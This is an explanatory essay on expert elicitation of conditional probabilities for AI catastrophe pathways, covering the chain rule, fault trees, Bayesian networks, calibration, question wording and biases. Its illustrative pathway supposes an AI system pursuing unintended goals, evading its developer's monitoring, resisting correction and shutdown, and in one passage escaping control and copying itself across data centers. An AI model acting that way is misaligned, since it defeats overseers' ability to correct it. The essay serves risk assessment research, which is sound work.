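# Eliciting conditional probabilities for AI catastrophe pathways from experts

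## What a pathway model needs from experts

A pathway model of AI catastrophe breaks a disaster into a sequence or network of events and gives each event a probability that depends on the earlier ones. Nobody can measure most of these probabilities, so analysts use expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from people who know the field and recording their reasons. The approach comes from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which engineers estimate the chance of an accident in a reactor or a spacecraft by combining the probabilities of smaller events.

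The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, is an early and famous case. About 50 commercial plants were running in the United States and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident, so the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured". Rasmussen's team combined data on pumps, pipes, valves and human error to estimate the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The industry then had some 200 reactor-years of experience without a melt, far too few to confirm or refute a rate that low.

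AI researchers have begun to borrow the method. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk as the product of how often a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to its end, and the size of the harm. The conditional probabilities belong to the second term. There is also some regulatory pressure to do this work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modeling by developers, but, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, it does not define the phrase, and the field has no consensus on its meaning.

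### The chain rule

The conditional probability P(B|A) is the probability of B on the supposition that A has happened. By definition it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), which rearranges to P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Treat "A and B" as one event, bring in a third event D, and the same step gives

P(A and B and D) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(D|A,B)

and so on for as many events as the pathway has. This is the chain rule. It holds for any events at all and assumes nothing about independence. That assumption enters only if the analyst writes plain P(D) where P(D|A,B) belongs.

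Engineers apply the rule to accident sequences. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA, describes a sequence in which something goes wrong, system A fails and system B works. The probability of the sequence is the probability of the initial mishap, times the probability that A fails given the mishap, times the probability that B works given the mishap and A's failure.

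A hypothetical AI pathway has four events, all occurring by 31 December 2035. The probabilities illustrate the arithmetic and do not come from experts.

| Event | Meaning | Illustrative probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A highly capable AI system is in wide deployment | P(C) = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| M | Given C, the system pursues goals its developers did not intend | P(M\|C) = 0.25 | 0.20 |
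| F | Given C and M, attempts to correct the system fail | P(F\|C,M) = 0.30 | 0.06 |
| H | Given C, M and F, mass harm follows | P(H\|C,M,F) = 0.20 | 0.012 |

The pathway has a probability of 1.2%. A real study would have to define "highly capable" and "mass harm" before asking experts for estimates. The 1.2% covers only this route, and leaves out cases where people do mass harm with an AI system that behaves as its developers intended.

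Because the result is a product, an error in any one factor changes it proportionally. Halving P(F|C,M), for example, halves the result. Errors can also compound. If the estimates for M, F and H could each be off by a factor of two in either direction, the pathway's probability could be anywhere from 0.15% to 9.6%. Those extremes require all three errors to go in the same direction, which could well happen if experts share a general optimism or pessimism about AI.

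### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree includes the courses of events that a single chain leaves out. It starts from an initiating event and branches at each later step according to whether that step happens. The tree for C-M-F-H has five end states: no deployment (0.20), deployment of a system with the intended goals (0.60), unintended goals that people correct (0.14), a failure to correct them without mass harm (0.048), and mass harm (0.012). These probabilities sum to one, which is a useful check. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives the general method, which is to multiply the probabilities along each sequence and then add the results for sequences that end in the same outcome. To include deliberate misuse, a modeler would give it its own branches and add its probability of mass harm to the 0.012, without counting any scenario twice.

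Fault trees run the other way, from an unwanted "top event" back to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it, joined by AND and OR gates. In practice the two kinds of tree are used together, and Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend a fault tree for any step of a sequence that is too complex to estimate directly from data. For example, attempts at correction might fail (F) because the operators never notice the problem, OR because they notice it AND retraining fails AND shutdown fails. Suppose the chance of not noticing is 0.2, the chance that retraining fails once they have noticed is 0.5, and the chance that shutdown then fails too is 0.25. The probability of F is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.3, the figure in the table.

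The tree replaces one hard question with three that may be easier, though all three still assume C and M. It also shows that not noticing is enough by itself to cause F, while the other failures must occur together. It cannot supply causes that nobody thought of. According to the NASA manual, a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges realistic.

Bayesian networks can represent more than a single line of events. Each node is an event or a condition, each arrow marks a dependence, and each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) draw a small network that relates misalignment, insufficient testing and adversarial attacks to harmful outcomes.

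A network is most useful where one cause affects several steps. Suppose that, given C, the probability that developers rushed their safety work is 0.5. M has probability 0.4 if they rushed and 0.1 if they did not, which averages to the 0.25 in the table. Suppose also that correction fails (F) with probability 0.35 after rushed work and 0.10 after careful work. The estimate of F is conditional on M, and M is evidence of rushing. It raises the probability of rushed work from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.8, so the correct probability of F is (0.8 × 0.35) + (0.2 × 0.10) = 0.30. An expert who leaves the probability of rushing at 0.5 will answer 0.225 instead, which would cut the final figure from 1.2% to 0.9%. In a longer chain, the same error at several steps would distort the final figure more.

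According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent. The assumption is rarely justified, since a system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. But modeling the dependencies requires many more estimates. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form forty-five. In a network, a yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no parents needs eight conditional probabilities, and one with ten parents needs 1,024, which is too many to ask of a panel. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

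### Why the data are missing

The catastrophes in AI pathway models have not happened, so modelers can't check their predictions against past events, as flood modelers can. Jackson and colleagues add that nobody has documented the near misses well either. Collections of smaller AI incidents exist, but they often establish that something went wrong without showing which tools or capabilities were involved, and it can be hard to tell how much the AI contributed to an incident and how much the human did.

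Rasmussen's team also lacked accident data, but engineers could divide a reactor into components, look up how often each one failed and combine the rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that this works badly for AI because a modern neural network does not divide into components with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways nobody has mapped.

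AI developers produce a great deal of test data, but most of it measures whether a system can do a task under test conditions. A pathway model needs the probability that somebody, or the system itself, does the task in the world, against whatever defenses exist, and that harm results. Murray and colleagues observe that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies set thresholds for capabilities but not for risk. Touzet and colleagues use capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which seems the right use for them. In the running example, experts might learn a lot about C and something about M from a good set of tests, but they would learn much less about H, which depends on how institutions respond.

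Developers frequently retrain their systems and replace them with new releases, so a failure rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. A pathway set in 2035 concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and testing today cannot remove that difficulty.

Expert judgment fills the gap left by scarce evidence, but it also depends on that evidence. Jackson and colleagues regard elicitation as partly a substitute for better evaluations, and they warn that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from. Wisakanto's group concludes that assessors should choose among broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than attempt precise probabilities. Bands better reflect how little anyone knows, but someone still has to choose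 their endpoints, and that choice is also a judgment about a conditional probability.

### Ignorance and chance

A probability of 0.25 can reflect either chance or a lack of knowledge. Before a fair coin is tossed twice, the probability of two heads is 0.25 because of chance, and studying the coin further will not change it. A student who has no idea which of four exam answers is correct may also give each one a probability of 0.25, but the correct answer is already fixed and the student doesn't know it. Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic.

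Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) further divide epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, which the NRC published for the nuclear industry. Parameter uncertainty concerns the value of an input, such as P(M|C). Model uncertainty arises when there are several defensible ways to model part of the system and none is clearly best. Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to the risk that the analyst left out of the model, knowingly or not. Experts who supply four numbers for C-M-F-H address only parameter uncertainty, so they may agree on all four even if the chain is wrong.

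As Touzet and colleagues argue, uncertainty about AI is largely epistemic. There is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and developers produce a system's behavior by optimizing on data, not by following a blueprint that would let anyone predict it. Whether a training method tends to produce unintended goals is presumably a fact about the method that better research could uncover. Chance plays a larger part further along the pathway, for instance in whether an operator happens to be looking at the right log on the right day. An expert's probability for M is therefore a degree of belief based on present evidence. It should change when the evidence does, and two competent experts with different evidence can reasonably give different probabilities.

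### What it means for a probability to be calibrated

Probabilities understood as degrees of belief are usually judged by their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. The statistician Philip Dawid gave a classic account in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same match holds at the other probabilities. Similarly, of all the intervals to which someone attaches 75% confidence, 75% should contain the true value. Dawid noted that none of this requires repeated trials under constant conditions. The questions can differ, which matters a great deal for experts whose field never offers the same question twice.

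Assessing calibration requires many questions. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that an 80% forecast of rain is not wrong if the day stays dry, because 80% does not mean certainty. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) makes the general point that one can compare a single forecast with only one outcome, and so can assess a collection of forecasts but not an individual forecast within it.

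Suppose that one expert gives the C-M-F-H pathway a 1% probability and another gives it 10%, and that 2035 ends without a catastrophe. The first expert thought that outcome 99% likely and the second thought it 90% likely, so the evidence favors the first by a ratio of only 1.1 to one. The conditional estimates are even harder to check, because if M never happens, the experts' answers about F and H can't be tested. On the illustrative numbers, there is a 20% chance that the answers about F can be tested and a 6% chance for those about H.

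Scoring rules can grade a single forecast. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) accepts that they quantify the intuition that 0.6 was somehow better than 0.4 if the event occurs, but denies that such comparisons can validate a prediction method. It also accepts that good past calibration gives some reason to expect a small error on the next prediction, but that reason is a modest one. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid treats overall calibration, where the average forecast matches the overall proportion of events, as a minimal sanity check. A forecaster who fails it is discredited, but passing proves little, because someone who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every morning will pass, as will someone who predicts each day's rain perfectly.

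An expert's track record is about the only evidence an analyst can collect before the target date on how accurate the expert's probabilities are. Some studies therefore include seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analyst knows or soon will. The analyst can then average the experts' probability distributions, either giving everyone the same weight (equal weighting) or giving more weight to experts who scored better on the seed questions (performance weighting).

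## Turning a pathway into questions experts can answer

The letters in the C-M-F-H chain are shorthand for the modeler. An expert needs a question that states an event, the conditions to assume and a date, and small changes to that question can change the answer. The analyst first defines the events, then writes out the conditions, sets the dates, decides how finely to split the chain, looks for causes that several events share, and finally chooses the form of the question.

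### Events, conditions and dates

A definition is good enough if an outsider with access to the facts could say, after the date, whether the event happened. "The system pursues goals its developers did not intend" fails this test because every large model sometimes does things its developers didn't intend, and nobody can look up its goals. A better version of M might be: "By 31 December 2035, three named auditors conclude that an AI system with at least a million users repeatedly took steps to evade its developer's monitoring."

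Two experts who disagree about that sentence are at least disagreeing about the same event. But the new event occurs only if somebody catches the system. An expert who thinks a capable system would hide its behavior well should give the new event a lower probability than the one the modeler cares about. The analyst then has to ask about detection separately or accept a looser definition.

Specialists in elicitation generally prefer to ask about observable events. In *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, a review of ways to ask experts how uncertain quantities depend on each other, Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) note that judgments about measurable things are easier to defend. They recount that experts in the nuclear sector refused to estimate a model's transfer coefficients directly. In a similar case, analysts asked how wide an atmospheric plume would be at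 various distances downwind, which the experts could picture, and calculated the model's parameters from the answers. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, ties questions about AI risk to benchmark scores, which are also observable.

Experts should have the written definitions in front of them during the interviews. Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, recommends this even for experts who helped draw the network. Renooij also prefers to use such experts, because newcomers may interpret the variables differently.

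The condition needs to be worded as carefully as the event. A question about F has to state both C and M in full, and should make the setting clear. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, repeat an old example in which a hammer hits a watch and the glass breaks. Most people blame the hammer, but if they hear that it happened during a routine test in a watch factory, they more often blame a defect in the glass. Likewise, experts will give different answers about F if one pictures M in a customer-service system and another pictures it in a military network. Too much detail is also a problem, because an answer about a military network is not an answer about AI systems in general.

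The same authors advise settling the probabilities of the conditioning events before asking about dependence. Otherwise each expert bases their answers on their own estimates of those probabilities, so the answers are not comparable, and some experts may refuse to continue.

The probability of F by a fixed date depends on when M happens. Suppose correction has a 10% chance of failing in each year after M. If M happens at the start of 2027, the chance of F by the end of 2035 is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. If M happens at the start of 2035, it is 10%. An expert who is asked only "given M, what is the probability of F by 2035?" would have to average over all the possible dates of M, and probably won't. The analyst can specify a date for M, and repeat the question for a second date if the answer is likely to differ much. The analyst can also ask about F "within three years of M", but then the chain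 no longer has a fixed end date of 2035.

### How finely to split the chain

The main argument for splitting is that different people know about different steps. A researcher who studies how models acquire goals may have good grounds for estimating M but none for estimating H, which a specialist in emergency planning would estimate better. Splitting also shows where experts disagree, since two experts who give the whole pathway 1% and 10% may agree on every step but one.

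Splitting a pathway into steps may also reduce errors in judgment. People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a plainer one that includes it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles describe an experiment in which most participants thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had more than one heart attack than to have had more than one heart attack. Experts could similarly overestimate the probability of an unsplit scenario in which an AI system escapes control, copies itself to other data centers and brings down a power grid. Renooij also reports that people find probabilities close to 0% or 100% hard to assess and are especially prone to overconfidence there. In the running example, splitting replaces one estimate of 1.2% with four between 20% and 80%.

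But every split adds a condition to all the later questions. By the tenth step, the expert has to imagine a world in which nine particular things have happened. Werner and colleagues found that experts grew more concerned as the list of conditions grew. Time is also limited, since Renooij advises against sessions of more than an hour. A finely divided chain also covers only one sequence of events. If the analyst divides F into "operators notice, then retraining fails, then shutdown fails", the chain leaves out operators who try shutdown first.

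Splitting a step in two is worthwhile when different evidence or expertise bears on each part, but not when experts would simply invent two numbers whose product is the one they already had in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees are a more formal approach that favors the questions whose answers would most change the final forecast. An analyst with a large enough panel can also give half the experts a coarse version of the chain and the other half a fine version. If the two groups' overall probabilities differ widely, the splitting itself is affecting the result.

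### Shared causes

Before asking about M and F, the analyst should list anything that would make both more likely. One candidate is that alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, is hard. The following numbers are again illustrative and replace those in the first table. They assume that C holds. F here means that the available correction methods fail a test on a deliberately corrupted system, which can happen whether or not M does.

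Suppose that "alignment is hard" has probability 0.5. If it is true, M has probability 0.9 and F has probability 0.7. If it is false, both have probability 0.1. Once the truth about alignment is fixed, M and F are independent. Then

P(M) = (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.50

P(F) = (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40

A modeler who multiplies these gets 0.20 for the probability that both happen. The correct calculation multiplies within each case first:

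P(M and F) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.315 + 0.005 = 0.32

Dividing by P(M) gives P(F|M) = 0.64, well above the 0.40 when nothing is known about M. As in the example of rushed safety work, M is evidence of the shared cause. It raises the probability that alignment is hard from 0.5 to 0.9, but it does not cause F.

If we add a third event with the same probabilities as F (0.7 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if not), the product of the three separate probabilities is 0.08, while the true joint probability is about 0.22. Assuming independence now understates the joint probability by a factor of almost 2.8, up from 1.6 with two events.

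An analyst can ask for P(F|M) directly and trust the expert to infer from M how hard alignment is. Or the analyst can add the cause, "alignment is hard", to the model and ask for five simpler numbers: the probability of the cause, and the probabilities of M and F with and without it. Adding the cause seems safer, because the inference is easy to overlook. But "alignment is hard" would fail the outsider test, and experts may not agree on what it means even after the fact.

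To test whether one cause is enough, the analyst can ask, "If you already knew that alignment was hard, would learning that M had happened change your answer about F?" If the expert says yes, something else connects the two events, perhaps a developer in a hurry, and the model needs another node or a direct arrow. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles credit Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, with the principle that when conditional independence fails, one should look for a hidden variable. When there are too many shared causes to list, engineers conducting a PRA represent them all with a single "common cause" factor.

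### The form of the question

The same belief about M and F can come out as several different numbers.

| Form | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct conditional | Given M, what is the probability of F? | 0.64 |
| Frequency | Of 100 worlds in which M happens, in how many does F happen? | 64 |
| Joint probability | What is the probability that M and F both happen? | 0.32 |
| Correlation | How strongly do M and F go together, from −1 to 1? | 0.49 |

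A fifth form, the probability of exceedance, suits quantities such as the number of deaths or the length of a delay. The analyst first asks the expert for the median of each quantity, the value it is equally likely to fall above or below. The analyst then asks, "Suppose the delay turns out longer than your median. What is the probability that deaths also exceed your median?" An answer of 0.5 means the expert sees no connection between the two.

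Most experiments on these forms used quantities with known statistics, so that the researchers could compare the answers with data. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, asked 58 business students about three pairs of monthly financial returns whose actual correlations were 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. For each pair, the students estimated the correlation directly, estimated the likely percentile of one quantity given the percentile of the other, and estimated a concordance probability. The concordance probability is the chance that, of two randomly chosen months, the one with the higher return on the first asset also has the higher return on the second. After conversion to correlations, the average errors were 0.24, 0.24 and 0.25. The students found the direct estimate somewhat easier, rating it 3.0 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, compared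 with about 3.8 for the other two.

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods in two experiments and found larger differences. Asking directly for a correlation gave the most accurate answers, produced no mathematically inconsistent ones, and seemed easier to participants than the other methods. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students who judged pairs such as height and weight, or a stock and its index. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth in accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied correlations outside the possible range.

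A third experiment complicates the case for correlations. *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts* (Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm, 2014) describes a study of nine graduate students and five researchers in the Netherlands. It used two models of sulfur dioxide from power stations in Alabama and fine particles in the air nearby. One model followed the real data, while in the other the experimenters changed the strengths of the relationships and made one of them negative. All 14 participants received large samples from both models a week in advance.

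The exceedance questions in this study were also frequency questions. Participants were told how many of 500,000 samples had above-median emissions from one group of stations, and estimated how many of those also had an above-median particle level. Later questions added more groups of stations, up to five conditions at once. For the correlation questions, participants estimated one correlation and then the ratios of others to it. Each participant answered one type of question for the first model and the other type for the second.

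| Average error in the estimated correlations | Real data | Altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance questions | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Correlation questions | 0.23 | 0.46 |

Correlation questions did much better on the real data but barely better on the altered data. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues observe that the first model made more physical sense, so participants may have relied on what they knew about pollution. They found no significant difference between the forms when they compared each participant's whole set of correlations with the true set. Errors also seemed to grow with the number of conditions, but this effect was significant in only one of the four groups. Each group had only seven people, so all of these results are tentative.

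Somebody who gives good probabilities for separate events will not necessarily give good conditional ones, which matters for any study that tests its experts. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues also scored the participants on questions about single quantities, and the best-calibrated member of one group was among the worst at judging dependence.

These experiments do not justify asking a panel on AI catastrophe to answer in correlations. Heights, stock prices and pollution levels vary over many cases, and people who have seen those cases can sense how the quantities move together, whereas M and F are one-off, yes-or-no events. Correlations between such events can also be hard to interpret. If A has probability 0.5 and B has probability 0.01, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.10, even if B never happens without A, and few experts would recognize 0.10 as the strongest possible link.

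Even for quantities, a single correlation doesn't determine how likely both are to be extreme at once, which matters in catastrophe models. Werner and colleagues point out that two joint distributions with the same rank correlation can give very different probabilities of this. Exceedance questions can address the problem if the analyst replaces the median with, say, the 95th percentile.

For yes-or-no steps, asking directly for the conditional probability, worded as a frequency, seems best. The answer can be used directly in the chain rule, and conditional probabilities were also the most common choice in the 53 case studies that Werner and colleagues collected. They cite evidence that frequencies make questions about single quantities easier and the answers more accurate. It is less clear whether this holds for conditional questions about unique events. Clemen and Reilly saw this difficulty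 with their concordance questions. These work well for height and weight, but an expert on an endangered tree frog would have to imagine two separate populations of it. They thought the method less useful for one-time events such as an extinction or global warming.

The wording "of 100 such worlds" has a similar weakness. If alignment is hard, it is presumably hard in every rerun of our own world. An expert who imagines 100 reruns might answer 70 or 10, depending on which case seems more likely, even though 64 would reflect the expert's uncertainty. The question should refer to 100 worlds that fit everything the expert now knows and in which M happens. Alignment will be hard in only some of them.

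Clemen and colleagues found that averaging one person's answers to several forms of a question could improve accuracy, but Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that adding experts generally helped much more than adding methods. Even if an expert's correlation for M and F were off by 0.25, the students' average error, the implied P(F|M) would be about 0.52 or 0.76 instead of 0.64. Both are closer to 0.64 than the 0.40 that comes from assuming independence.

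### Keeping the tables small

Each yes-or-no parent of an event in a network doubles the number of questions about that event. The easiest remedy is to remove arrows that make little difference. Some parents matter only in certain circumstances. For example, the quality of an off switch is irrelevant if the operators never notice a problem, so one question can cover every kind of switch in that case.

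Another remedy is to assume a rule by which the causes combine. The best-known rule is the noisy-OR, in which each cause can produce the effect by itself and the causes act independently. The expert gives one probability for each cause, supposing that all other causes are absent. If three causes would produce the effect with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the effect fails to appear only if all three fail to produce it. With all three present, its probability is

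1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.496

A "leaky" version adds a background probability for causes outside the model. If that probability is 0.05, the result rises to about 0.52. Three causes need four numbers instead of eight, and ten causes need eleven.

Werner and colleagues describe an experiment by Zagorecki and Druzdzel in which people learned about three causes of "anti-gravity" in an imaginary rock by playing with a simulation. Their answers to the leaky noisy-OR questions came closest to what they had observed, and their direct conditional probabilities were furthest off. This is encouraging for causes that act separately, but it doesn't help with causes that reinforce each other. If correction fails only when the monitoring is poor and the system is deceptive, the expert will say that neither cause produces F alone, and the rule will give F a low probability even when both are present.

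Analysts can also ask about only some combinations of causes and interpolate the rest, or use verbal scales. A method from the study of human error in nuclear plants, known as THERP, has the assessor choose a level of dependence between two errors and then applies the formula

P(B|A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1)

where K is 0 for complete dependence, 1 for high, 6 for medium and 19 for low. For P(F) = 0.40, "high" gives 0.70, "medium" gives 0.49 and "low" gives 0.43, so the true 0.64 in the example lies between high and medium. The formula has a surprising effect on rare events. If P(B) is 0.01, even "low" dependence raises it to 0.06. Words are quick to elicit, but the numbers behind them come from whoever designed the scale.

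Rough estimates can be enough for many of the entries in a large probability table. Renooij describes a procedure in which experts give quick initial estimates, the analyst calculates which of them affect the result most, and the experts spend their remaining time on those.

### How answers go wrong

The most common way to misread a conditional probability question is to confuse P(A|B) with P(B|A). In the first table, mass harm on the C-M-F-H route always involves unintended goals, so P(M|H) is 1, while P(H|M) is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. An expert who confused the two would report a 6% risk as a certainty. Doctors have confused the probability of a positive X-ray given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles list several explanations for this mistake, including neglect of how common each event is and a tendency to read the condition as the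 cause. Asking for frequencies helps because the phrase "of 100 worlds in which M happens" makes clear which group to start from. Some people also take "the probability of M and F" to mean that M comes first and F follows, so they give P(F|M) instead of the joint probability.

Beliefs about causes affect people's answers even when the question is clear. Tversky and Kahneman asked which is more probable, that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two probabilities are equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Of the 165 people who answered, 75 called them equal, 69 thought the first was higher, and 21 thought the second was. Every step in an AI pathway runs from cause to effect, so experts may overestimate its conditional probabilities.

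Another error is to ignore the condition. An expert who thinks correction has a 40% chance of failing overall may also give 0.40 for P(F|M). Other experts adjust their estimate in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists have often observed when people revise probabilities. Asking for P(F|M) and P(F|not M) together makes the condition harder to ignore. So does asking the expert to describe, before giving a number, what else would probably be true if M had happened.

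Answers can also depend on how the outcomes are listed. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, call this partition dependence and describe it as a bias toward the "ignorance prior", which gives every listed outcome an equal share. Suppose an expert believes that catastrophe has a probability of 10% but gives an answer halfway between that belief and equal shares. If the choices are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the expert will say 30%. If the list instead splits catastrophe into misalignment, misuse and accident, the expert's probabilities for those three will add up to 42.5%. The analyst has to choose some list, but can try a second one and see whether the answer changes. Renooij's advice to ask for the probability of both an event and its complement serves a similar purpose.

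### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost anything look improbable by listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance, but he won the nomination.

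Yudkowsky attributes the error to three causes. First, people don't update enough on the earlier stages having happened. A candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start, just as a world in which M and F have both happened is very probably one where alignment is hard. Second, people are reluctant to give conditional probabilities close to one. If ten stages each have a true probability of 0.95, the product is about 60%, but an expert who says 0.85 for each will get about 20%. Third, the list of stages usually covers only one route to the outcome.

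These dangers are real for AI pathway models, but they don't make staged estimates worthless. If the conditional probabilities are right, a chain of twenty stages gives the same answer as a chain of two, so the remedy is to get those probabilities right and add the missing routes. Critics also need another way to estimate the total, and judging a vivid scenario as a whole is open to the conjunction fallacy, which makes the estimate too high. Splitting catastrophe into many routes can also inflate the total. Someone who lists ten independent routes and is unwilling to put any of them below 5% will arrive at a total of at least 40%.

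We don't know which bias is larger for AI catastrophe. The charge is most useful when the critic names a specific stage and explains why its probability, given the earlier stages, should be higher. An analyst can prepare for it by also asking each expert to estimate the probability of the whole pathway directly. If that estimate is far from the product of the stage probabilities, the expert has a reason to recheck both, though the gap doesn't show which is wrong.

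### Learning that A happened and making A happen

"If M, how likely is F?" can be a question about evidence or about the effects of an action. In the shared-cause example, learning that M has happened raises the probability of F from 0.40 to 0.64, because M is a sign that alignment is hard. If researchers instead produce M on purpose, by training a system to have bad goals whatever the difficulty of alignment, their success is not evidence about that difficulty, and the probability of F stays at 0.40. Pearl writes the second probability as P(F|do(M)).

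The chain rule uses the evidential version, P(F|M), but policy decisions require the causal one. Although P(F|not M) is 0.16 in the example, preventing M would not cut the risk of F from 0.40 to 0.16, because alignment would be exactly as hard as before. A government that relied on the pathway's conditionals would overestimate the benefit of preventing M.

The wording of the question should make clear which version the analyst wants. "Suppose you learn on 1 January 2036 that M happened" presents M as evidence. "Suppose governments ban the training of larger models in 2030" is ambiguous, because a ban might reduce the danger, but news of one would also suggest that something had frightened governments into passing it. To ask about the effect of the ban, the analyst should specify that it happens for unrelated reasons and that everything up to 2030 is as the expert would otherwise expect.

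### Checking the answers

Any set of conditional probabilities has to obey the laws of probability, and the analyst can check this while the expert is still in the room. The most useful check is

P(B) = P(B|A)P(A) + P(B|not A)P(not A)

For M and F, the formula gives (0.64 × 0.5) + (0.16 × 0.5) = 0.40, which matches the expert's P(F). If an expert gives 0.30 for P(F|not M) and keeps the other answers, the formula gives 0.47 instead, so one of the numbers has to change. The formula also implies that P(B) must lie between P(B|A) and P(B|not A). An expert who gives the same figure for P(F) and P(F|M) but a lower one for P(F|not M) has given inconsistent answers, and has probably ignored the condition in P(F|M).

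Other checks need no extra theory. The probability of M and F together can't exceed the probability of either, and can't be less than P(M) + P(F) − 1. P(F|M)P(M) must also equal P(M|F)P(F). In the example, P(M|F) is 0.80 and both products are 0.32. A table of all the combinations can help.

| | F | Not F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Not M | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

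Werner and colleagues report that experts in an early study gave far better conditional probabilities once they had such a table.

If F makes sense only when M has happened, as in the original chain, P(F|not M) does not exist, so the main formula can't be used to check the expert's answers. The analyst can still ask for P(not F|C,M) and check whether it and P(F|C,M) add up to one, or repeat some questions later to see whether the expert gives the same answers.

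When a check fails, the expert should decide what to change. Software can find the nearest coherent set of numbers, but the expert may not believe them. Software can also limit each new answer to the range that earlier answers allow, but Werner and colleagues warn that this makes the task less intuitive. Limiting answers this way would also hide the contradictions that show where an expert has misunderstood a question. Passing every check doesn't prove that the answers are accurate. An expert who treats M and F as independent and gives 0.40 for P(F), P(F|M) and P(F|not M) is coherent whether or not M and F are actually independent.

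## Choosing the panel and running the sessions

An analyst can elicit conditional probabilities for an AI catastrophe pathway from domain experts, trained forecasters or, more recently, language models instructed to answer as experts.

### Who should answer

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) argue in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that good judgment under uncertainty requires an expert to know the subject, adapt that knowledge to unfamiliar circumstances, and express both the knowledge and its uncertainty in numbers.

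Domain experts usually know the subject. A researcher who trains large models may have seen unintended goals appear in ways that no published paper describes, but may never have given a probability and then found out how good it was. Forecasters with strong records in prediction tournaments have had plenty of that practice, but their knowledge of machine learning comes mostly from reading. Their records also usually come from questions that resolved within months or a few years, so those records may be weak evidence of how well they can forecast a pathway that ends in 2035. Both groups will find it hard to adapt their knowledge to new circumstances, since nobody has yet worked in a world where M and F have both happened.

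A language model is trained on more text than any human panelist has read, and it can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon. But it has no experience inside a laboratory, it lacks information from after its training data ends unless the analyst supplies it, and its answer may just repeat the most common opinion in the text it was trained on.

Jackson and colleagues list elicitation methods among the open questions of AI risk modeling, but health economists have settled on a convention. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing people who know the quantities over people trained in probability, though it also reports that almost none of the available choices of method has much empirical support. The same preference seems sensible for AI, because an analyst can teach someone to use probabilities in a day, but not machine learning.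 A few forecasters are still worth including, since they will ask how often anything like M has happened before.

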